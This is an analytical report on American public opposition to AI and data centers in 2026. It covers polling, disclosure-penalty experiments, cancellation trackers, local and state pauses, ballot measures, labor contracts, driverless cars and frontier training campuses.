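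Annenberg found that people who used AI often were much less pessimistic about it, but 60 percent of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month. If dislike of AI were the main cause of the opposition, the two groups should differ more. Opposition also rose by 12 points while views of AI stayed about the same. People may have disliked AI all along and only recently learned to connect data centers with it, but this would explain the rise and not the similarity between users and nonusers.

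Local costs therefore probably matter more than Public First and the National Security Institute suggest. Between January and August, the share of adults in Pew's surveys who said data centers were mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30 to 49 percent, more than any other complaint Pew measured. Developers can do something about noise, water and electricity bills. *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a Global Strategy Group report on its polling for the campaign group Climate Power, found that voters were receptive to local data centers powered by clean energy. Climate Power promotes clean energy, so this result needs confirmation from a pollster with a neutral client.

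Few opponents of data centers seem to be reacting to one they know. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, reports Milltown's finding that only 8 percent of opponents live near one, but Milltown asked whether people knew of one near their home. Pew found that 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center, so many of them evidently don't know it is there. Pew also found that people near data centers and people far from them hold similar views. This suggests that, for the average person within five miles, news coverage and conversation shape opinion more than proximity does, though people close enough to hear the cooling fans may feel differently.

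### The United States and other countries

Public First also surveyed other countries earlier in 2026, and *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls the strong opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment". If that is right, American opposition may move data centers abroad more than it reduces their number. But a country's average opinion is a poor guide to what happens at a particular site. Milltown Partners' *Behind the backlash* notes that opposition groups are multiplying in both Europe and the United States, and a small group can delay a project that most people don't mind.

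People in countries that trust AI more may also use it more. Within the United States, people who use AI more are more optimistic about it. In the Annenberg survey, 54 percent of nonusers expected AI to harm the country, compared with 40 percent of light users and 29 percent of heavy users. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, income, party and other characteristics.

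A link between optimism about AI and use of it doesn't show which causes the other, and comparing countries would make that harder to tell. A country with a young population might trust AI more and use it more even if neither caused the other. Following the same kind of people over time is more informative, because if trust drives use, their use should fall when they lose trust.

### Rising use, falling enthusiasm

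Alberto cites a 2026 Gallup survey of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29, which found that they used AI about as much as before but were less enthusiastic about it. The share who felt excited about AI had fallen by 14 points in a year, to 22 percent, and the share who felt angry had risen by 9 points, to 31 percent. Even among daily users, excitement had fallen by 18 points.

The US Census Bureau estimates that the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to about 22 percent in July 2026. The two surveys measure different decisions, because a 17-year-old who resents AI can stop using it, while an employee who resents it may have to use whatever the company buys. The growth in business use therefore doesn't show that workers have accepted AI, only that their objections haven't stopped more firms from adopting it.

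A better comparison uses the attitudes and habits of the same people. In the Annenberg survey, 21 percent of adults had not used AI in the past month, 34 percent had used it many times or almost every day, and the remaining 45 percent were light users. The last column of the table is each group's size multiplied by the share of that group that expected AI to harm the country.

| Use in the past month | Share of adults | Pessimists within the group | Pessimists as a share of all adults |
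|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 54% | 11% |
| Light | 45% | 40% | 18% |
| Heavy | 34% | 29% | 10% |

The last column adds up to the 39 percent of adults who were pessimistic. More than 70 percent of these pessimists (about 28 of the 39 points) had used AI in the past month. There were nearly as many pessimists among the heavy users as among the nonusers.

The table also puts an upper limit on how much nonuse could be protest. Almost half of nonusers did not expect AI to harm the country, so most of them presumably stayed away for some other reason, such as having no need for it. At most 11 percent of adults avoided AI because they were pessimistic about its effect on the country, and the share may be lower, since many pessimistic nonusers may also have had no need for it. Some people who are hopeful about AI may still avoid it to protect their privacy, which was the worst-rated of 13 areas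 in the survey. A few people counted as nonusers have probably used AI without noticing, since companies build it into search engines and phones.

The Census Bureau's percentage doesn't distinguish firms that object to AI from firms that don't need it. A plumbing company may have no task for AI, while a law firm may have several but forbid it for fear of leaking clients' secrets. Both count as nonusers, but only the law firm would start using AI if its worries went away.

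### What happens when people learn that AI did the work

Experiments can measure reactions to AI more directly than polls, because researchers can show everyone the same work and change only what they say about its origin. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest set, 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants, conducted between March 2023 and June 2024. In most of them, participants read a short text by ChatGPT. The researchers told some of them, chosen at random, that AI had written it and told others that a person had.

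Believing that AI was involved lowered ratings by 6.2 percent on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. That is a small effect. In an experiment with poems, described in an early version of the work by Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), *Art-ificial Intelligence*, the two groups' ratings of creativity differed by 0.184 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that a random reader who credits a poet gives a higher rating than a random reader who credits ChatGPT is

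Φ(0.184/√2) ≈ 0.55,

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Without any effect the chance would be 0.50.

The penalty for crediting AI was small but hard to remove. Some participants read an article about AI's impressive abilities, and some saw the AI given a name and a picture, but neither approach reliably reduced the penalty. Describing the text as the work of a person who had used AI didn't reduce it either. In one experiment, the researchers replaced ChatGPT's writing with five stories that had won a human writing competition. Crediting AI lowered the stories' appeal by 0.393 points, and crediting a person who used AI lowered it by 0.390 (*Online Appendix*). The quality of the writing can't be the cause, because everyone read the same stories.

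Raj and colleagues think readers rate AI writing lower because they find it less authentic. In every experiment that measured perceived authenticity, this penalty disappeared once the researchers accounted for it. This is suggestive, but the same readers rated authenticity and appeal in the same sitting, so someone who dislikes the idea of an AI author may have marked the story down on both.

People who rate a story lower because they think AI wrote it may still be willing to pay as much for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked 654 people to judge a short story and then to say how much they would pay, and how much work they would do, to finish reading it. Those who thought AI had written the story judged it more harshly but offered just as much money and work. Almost 40 percent of participants said afterward that they would have paid less for a story by AI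 than for the same story by a human (Stuff, 2025), but the two groups' offers didn't show this difference.

The experiment could have missed a small difference, however. With about 327 people in each group, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of

2.8 × √(1/327 + 1/327) ≈ 0.22

standard deviations, which is larger than the 0.18 by which ratings of the poems differed. Readers halfway through a story may also pay to learn the ending whoever wrote it. So Abel and Johnson's result is good evidence that a label doesn't drive most readers away, but it can't show that labels never cost a seller anything. Raj and colleagues looked for an effect on payment too, by asking whether readers would give up a 10-cent bonus to read another text. They found none, but that experiment also found no clear penalty in ratings when the AI had no name or picture, so it says little about whether people pay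 for work they rate poorly.

The penalty may not extend to practical writing. *Man vs. machine*, an experiment with research blogs in eleven countries, found that readers did not distrust text they knew was written by AI. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* reports a similar result for messages about public policy. As with fiction, participants in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* thought less of pictures labeled as AI-made, though the effect was weaker when they weren't directly comparing them with human work. Labels probably matter less for most writing at work, because its readers mostly want it to be correct, whereas readers of a novel often care who wrote it. These experiments don't test how managers treat an employee who admits to using AI, which may matter more to a worker deciding whether to use it openly.

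### From opinions to votes

A poll should predict behavior best when the action takes little effort or money and closely resembles the question. Local votes on data centers meet both conditions. In the November 2026 elections, people in at least 38 American jurisdictions voted to limit or ban data centers, according to Pew, which is consistent with the polls. But these votes tend to take place where opponents are already organized, so they don't show how an average county would vote.

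Voters choosing between candidates have to weigh data centers against every other issue. In Pew's fall survey, 58 percent disliked political leaders who support building data centers locally, and only 9 percent liked them. Yet the New York Times and Siena poll found that data centers were not a priority for most voters, although 38 percent wanted to ban further construction. Many of those 38 percent may have backed a candidate who disagreed with them about data centers but agreed with them about the economy.

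Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) presents evidence that the issue did change votes. In a YouGov poll for The Economist, released on October 12, support for Democrats among people living within about a mile of a data center had risen from 54 to 61 percent since May. Nationally, it had risen from 53 to 55 percent. Few people live that close to a data center, so the larger rise may be due to chance. If each poll included 150 such respondents, the margin of error for the change would be about 11 points. Pew's finding that people who live near data centers and people who live far from them think alike is another reason for doubt.

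Opposition remained high after the election. On November 23, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gave a figure well below Heatmap's 75 percent, but the difference is not evidence of a decline because Rasmussen uses its own wording and sample. In June, it had told respondents that the industry was building data centers "needed to meet the demand" from AI before asking for their view. Only a new poll by Heatmap, Annenberg or another pollster with an earlier figure of its own could show whether opinion has begun to recover.

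Developers can't use even an accurate poll to predict how many opponents will act. Mother Jones cites a count of at least 268 local opposition groups, which together claim to organize more than 300,000 people. That is roughly 0.1 percent of American adults, though most adults tell pollsters they don't want a data center nearby. But a hearing room holds a few hundred people, so a group can fill one with a small share of its county's residents.

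## Resistance in action: data centers, workplaces and streets

Local opposition ended at least 25 American data center projects in 2025, up from six in 2024, according to Heatmap's research service, Heatmap Pro. Those 25 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts (GW) of power, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). New York City's demand peaks at about 10 GW. In the first quarter of 2026, Heatmap counted at least 20 more cancellations, of projects totaling over $41 billion and at least 3.5 GW. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) put the value of projects canceled in the first nine months of the year at $260 billion or more, half of it in the third quarter.

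### What counts as a canceled project

Other trackers get different totals for the same months. Relae, a climate services company formerly called Carbon Direct, found that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure for the quarter.

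*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Denials and bans leave a public record of who stopped a project, but outsiders have to infer why a developer withdrew, and one that has run out of money may prefer to blame local opposition.

Heatmap News surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media, and counts projects canceled "after sustained local opposition". This doesn't establish that the opposition caused the cancellations. Costs are disclosed for only about 60 percent of projects, so Heatmap considers its $260 billion total an undercount. If the same share holds for canceled projects, and those with undisclosed costs cost as much on average as the rest, the true total would be about $433 billion ($260 billion / 0.6).

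Data Center Watch, another research group, uses the wider category "blocked or delayed", which counts a six-month delay the same as a cancellation. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 such projects, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives the group's figures for the second quarter. Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) includes only projects in which opposition "played a key role". By February it had found four cancellations that year, plus four projects unlikely to go ahead. Industrial Info counts projects regardless of cause.

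| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap News | Canceled after sustained local opposition | July–September 2026 | Not stated | About $130 billion |
| Relae | Stopped by community opposition | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed by local opposition | January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
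| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed by local opposition | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Industrial Info | Canceled (132) or on hold (54), for any reason | Construction due to start 2025–2027 | 186 | $97.7 billion |

Industrial Info's total covers all causes, yet it is smaller than Heatmap's total for opposition alone in a single quarter. The two must therefore cover different projects and dates, or value the projects differently.

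Projects also fail for reasons other than local opposition. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of the 140 data centers due to open that year to open late or never (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no signs of construction, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment alongside opposition as causes. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) argued, also in February, that grid connections held up large operators more than local approval did. By August the property firm CBRE had added local approvals to power and fiber as constraints (Vincent, 2026, *CBRE*). A project can easily have all of these problems at once, and a tracker of opposition will count it if neighbors objected,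 whatever else went wrong.

### Local bans and state pauses

Over 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data centers, according to Heatmap figures in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). That is just over 1 percent of the roughly 39,000 county, municipal and township governments in the United States. But a town that no developer wants has no reason to pass a ban, so the 530 probably include many places where developers did want to build.

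States have gone further. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide data center ban early in the year, according to Data Center Watch. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on new facilities. President Trump accused her of acting for political reasons (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*).

Texas had two pauses on data centers, one on grid approvals and one on environmental permits, which news reports have often confused. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center that wanted to join the state's grid (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving power for data centers of 75 megawatts or more the same day, and that on September 21 Abbott also told the state's environmental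 agency to withhold permits for them. The agency resumed permitting on November 16, but as of November 28 there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's reports were due on December 10.

In October, two campaign groups noticed that some construction permits were still going through despite the permit pause. The agency then suspended those permits and shut down its electronic filing system so that its staff would see every application on paper, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (Kern, 2026) reports that the first permit after the pause apparently went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project.

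More pauses may follow. *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), by Cleanview, a company that tracks construction with satellite images, counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised one. These states account for 41 percent of the country's planned data center capacity.

### The November votes

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Ohio voters passed 21 restrictions. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a national count of 44 restrictive measures. These counts depend on which measures are included, and Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026),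 for instance, includes nonbinding advisory questions.

Many of the measures stop short of a ban, and some last only 180 days. In the Midwest, the most common kind caps a facility's power, typically at 25 megawatts. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so a 25-megawatt site could hold about 18,000 of them. Running at 35 percent of their peak speed, those chips could pre-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro in about 18 days. But 25 megawatts is too little for a leading American training campus, which may need 25 times as much power or more. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports a stricter measure in Kansas, a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

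Across the measures, 77 percent of voters sided against data centers, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Capital B also repeats a claim that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, but the claim comes from a group that opposes data centers.

Races between candidates are harder to interpret. In Texas, Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. But Abbott had imposed the pauses himself, so voters weren't choosing between a supporter and an opponent of the industry. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. But a professor at Ohio Northern University, quoted by Fox 2 Detroit, cautioned against attributing such results directly to data centers.

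### What Washington can override

The Trump administration wants more data centers but has found no quick way around local limits. A 2025 executive order speeds up federal permits, but that doesn't help a developer who lacks a local permit. The Commerce Department has considered issuing guidance to states, but each state could ignore it. An adviser described the guidance at a conference in November, where an AT&T executive argued for federal permitting rules that would supersede conflicting state ones (Saxena (2026), in *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States*). Overcash (2026), in *How Trump can fight data center bans*, argues that the president already has the legal powers to override state pauses, though no court has tested that claim.

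States could also overrule their own towns, as several have done to get housing built. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) calls this unlikely because data centers are much less popular than homes.

Federal land is the most practical route. The administration has promoted building data centers there partly as a way to get past state and local opposition, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). At least a dozen Democrats have proposed or backed bills to forbid data centers there, and their party takes control of Congress in January 2027. But with 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and many more to override a veto.

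### A campus in Ashburn and a project in Tucson

Loudoun County, Virginia, has about 233 data center buildings, which brought in around $1.2 billion in property tax in fiscal 2026, roughly 39 percent of the county's budget. Amazon still had to give up a new campus there in 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which draws on The Washington Post and the property news site Bisnow, describes what happened.

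Early in 2026 Amazon bought a 122-acre university campus in Ashburn for $427 million, about four times its assessed value, because the zoning seemed to allow data centers. In late July it filed a plan for four buildings totaling more than 800,000 square feet. A county supervisor promised to fight the plan "every step of the way", and many residents objected. By September the county and Amazon disagreed about what the zoning allowed. They settled in October. Amazon agreed never to build data centers on the land, to give the county 25 acres and $5 million for housing, and not to sue. Most of the site will become homes and shops.

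This would count as a developer withdrawal under Relae's categories, even though the county's reading of its zoning law was a major cause. Amazon could have gone to court but chose not to, perhaps because it has invested more than $63 billion in the county since 2011 and needs officials' goodwill there. A developer with no other business in the county might have sued.

Tucson's Project Blue shows how recording a company's withdrawal in a tracker can mislead, because the project may continue without that company. Clark and Halsey record that Amazon withdrew because of local concern about how much water the cooling would use. The city council had refused in August 2025 to annex the site, which would have given it city water. The developer continued outside the city limits with an air-cooled design. A photograph in Improve the News' *Study* (2026) shows a protester at a data center construction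 site in Tucson on May 28, most likely the same project. Local opposition drove away the project's first customer and led to a change in its cooling system, but it doesn't seem to have stopped construction.

### The industry's case and the opponents' case

Developers and their allies argue that communities turn down money when they refuse a data center. Trump wrote that communities would refuse only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", and after the Ashburn deal he urged developers to pay residents a "dividend". The companies also say critics exaggerate the water problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claims that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond, according to Tom's Hardware. Construction unions have mostly supported the projects because they provide steady work.

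Loudoun's tax revenue is good evidence for this case, but the promise of permanent jobs is weaker. Oracle representatives have said that the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI, will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, while the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run it at about 100. Kern, who reports both figures, adds that rents in Abilene have risen by nearly 50 percent.

Opponents say that data centers burden residents through their electricity bills, water and air while the profits go elsewhere. An organizer in northern Florida told Capital B that people he canvassed almost always brought up utility bills and data centers, and that companies choose marginalized and mostly Black communities for their sites. Capital B traces much of the current opposition to Black-led groups in Memphis that fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site. It adds that Black environmental activists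 have long demanded a say in whether their communities host such facilities at all. Payments can't fully meet that demand. UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed* reports that a developer in the state offered households $10,000 each to support a project that officials had already rejected, and that some residents said it wasn't enough.

Opponents have partly won on electricity bills. A 2025 Texas law makes large users pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. A federal bill that would make data centers pay the full cost of their transmission upgrades cleared a procedural vote in the Senate on November 9. The Louisiana utility Entergy claims Meta's payments for 7 GW of power will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. These terms make a project more expensive but don't prevent it.

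### Gigawatts lost and gigawatts built

Construction is much larger than the cancellations reported in gigawatts.

| | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Canceled after local opposition, all of 2025 | At least 4.7 GW |
| Canceled after local opposition, first quarter of 2026 | At least 3.5 GW |
| Construction started, third quarter of 2026 | 8.4 GW |
| Construction started, latest 12 months | 38 GW |
| Under construction, November 2026 | 58 GW |
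| Operating, November 2026 | 65 GW |

The last four rows come from Cleanview. Comparing Heatmap's third-quarter total of $130 billion with that quarter's construction requires a price per gigawatt. Heatmap's first-quarter figures imply about $12 billion. Cleanview estimates that the data centers started in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip, or roughly $30 billion per gigawatt. The second price is probably higher because it includes the chips. At those two prices, $130 billion is about 4 to 11 GW. Opposition may therefore have canceled anywhere from half to more than all of the capacity that developers began to build in the third quarter.

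Canceled capacity isn't the same as lost capacity, however. The loss is

C × p × (1 − r),

where C is the canceled capacity, p is the chance that the project would otherwise have gone ahead, and r is the share that developers replace elsewhere. If both p and r were one half, the third quarter's loss would be 1 to 3 GW. Nobody has measured either number, but p is clearly well below 1. Texas's queue of large power users reached 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, and its chief utility regulator expects much of it never to arrive. When ERCOT sorted its applications in September, it put 66 GW in its top tier and excluded 302 GW from the first round of study.

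There is some evidence on r. Customers leased a record 13.5 GW of data center capacity in North America in the third quarter, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026), a Greek summary of a report by the research firm DatacenterHawk. Atlanta has overtaken Northern Virginia in construction. Both facts are consistent with projects having moved, but developers also go to Atlanta for its power supply. Big operators mostly expand campuses they already have, as Clark and Halsey point out, so small companies that need a new site are more likely to lose a project permanently. Owners of approved sites face less competition and can charge higher rents.

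Construction starts fell in the third quarter, by 28 percent from the spring's record. Cancellations in those months can explain little of the drop, since most ended proposals that were far from construction. In October starts recovered to 4.6 GW, the second-highest monthly total on record. Data centers open about two years after the decision to build them, so the 2026 cancellations should reduce operating capacity mainly in 2028.

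### Contracts on AI at work

Employees have less power than a zoning board, but some unions have bargained over AI. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023. Under their contract, AI can't be credited as a writer, and studios can't force writers to use it and must tell them when material they're given was written by AI. AI text also doesn't count as source material, so a studio can't generate a rough script and pay a writer the lower rate for adapting it. Film and television actors, who struck for 118 days the same year, won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and to be paid for them.

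These terms regulate pay, credit and consent more than the use of AI itself. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, and studios may use it to summarize scripts or plan budgets. The contract could even lead more writers to use AI openly, since those who know the rules have less reason to hide it.

Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts won a stricter clause after a three-day strike in October 2024. Their six-year contract bars fully automated equipment, meaning machines that work without any human control. Ports may still install partly automated cranes if they protect jobs. The limits mostly apply to cranes and vehicles, not to the language models that frontier developers sell.

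It is hard to tell whether any of these contracts slowed adoption. Studios rarely disclose how they use AI, so it is hard to compare AI use in union and nonunion workplaces before and after the contracts. Hollywood employment figures can't isolate the effect either, because streaming companies were cutting their spending at the same time. Such contracts also have limited reach. Only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, so even if every unionized company stopped adopting AI, most of the market would remain open. This is consistent with the continued growth in the share of firms using AI. Contracts could matter more in industries where nearly everyone is in the union, like the ports.

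### Driverless cars

In August 2023, San Francisco officials asked California regulators not to let Waymo and Cruise expand their driverless taxi services. The city had no power to block the expansion, and the state approved it. Two months later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle. Within weeks, the state suspended Cruise's permits because of the crash and the company's handling of it. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service in December 2024.

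Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept its permits. By its own figures, its paid rides grew from about 100,000 a week in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025 and 400,000 by February 2026, doubling roughly every nine months. Crowds burned its cars in San Francisco in 2024 and in Los Angeles in 2025. Like the machine breakers of 1830, they destroyed some equipment but did not change who was allowed to use it.

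Opponents of driverless cars have done better where the law already favored them. New York State requires a human driver. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited driverless services outside New York City. Taxi drivers campaigned against the plan, and she dropped it a month later because it lacked support in the legislature. In Boston, councilors have proposed requiring a person in every car, which would remove most of the savings from going driverless.

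Cities that refused Waymo limited its market more than its technical progress, because it could still grow quickly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in the meantime. New York is the country's largest taxi market, and a company that can't enter it loses customers and experience of driving there. Safety problems restrict Waymo even where it operates. In November 2026 The Verge reported that its cars were off highways again.

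### The largest training sites

Frontier developers care most about a few very large campuses, and construction continued on several of them through the worst months of the backlash. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings in Abilene, about 618 megawatts by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch thinks the last two came online around November 1, which would have been during the Texas grid pause, but Oracle hasn't confirmed this.

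According to Cleanview, October's construction starts also included a 720-megawatt building for Anthropic in West Virginia, a 461-megawatt one for Oracle and OpenAI in Michigan, and a 450-megawatt one for Microsoft in Abilene. The Michigan site had met strong resistance. The township board refused to rezone the land in September 2025, but the developer sued in state court and the township settled within weeks. The opposition delayed the site briefly at most. Pennsylvania congressman Rob Bresnahan has since introduced a bill to protect towns from lawsuits by developers whose data centers they reject, according to UA.News. It would cover only federal lawsuits, so it would not apply to a state suit like the one in Michigan.

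A longer delay would leave a developer short of compute. If its training compute normally grows 4.1-fold a year and its next site opens three months late, it has about 30 percent less compute than planned until the site opens (4.1^(−0.25) ≈ 0.70). Rivals with finished campuses would gain on it, and a delay that affected every American developer equally would mainly help foreign ones.

Developers are also building their own power plants. xAI's Colossus 2 has relied on dozens of gas turbines, Amazon plans a 35-turbine plant, and Chevron is building one for Microsoft that needs no grid connection. They are probably doing this mainly to avoid the wait for a connection, since companies began before the opposition grew. On-site power avoids a grid pause like ERCOT's, but a gas plant needs an air permit, which Texas also withheld for eight weeks. It also gives neighbors another reason to object.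 Tom's Hardware reports that 59 of the turbines at Colossus 2 had no permit and that Amazon's plant may become the country's largest single source of carbon dioxide.

There is little sign so far that developers are leaving the country. Customers leased 18 GW of capacity worldwide in the third quarter, according to TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026), which cites the same DatacenterHawk report. North America accounted for about three quarters of that total, Asia and the Pacific for 3.4 GW, and Europe for 1.1 GW. Moving abroad would not necessarily avoid protests either. In November more than 100 groups demonstrated in 15 European countries, and residents have resisted projects in Chile, India, Japan, Malaysia and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun*.

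American companies may not have the option of building data centers overseas. On November 20 Trump said he would not allow it and spoke of a "tremendous tax" on companies that tried. The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) notes that the White House didn't explain how a ban would work and that only Congress can impose a tax.
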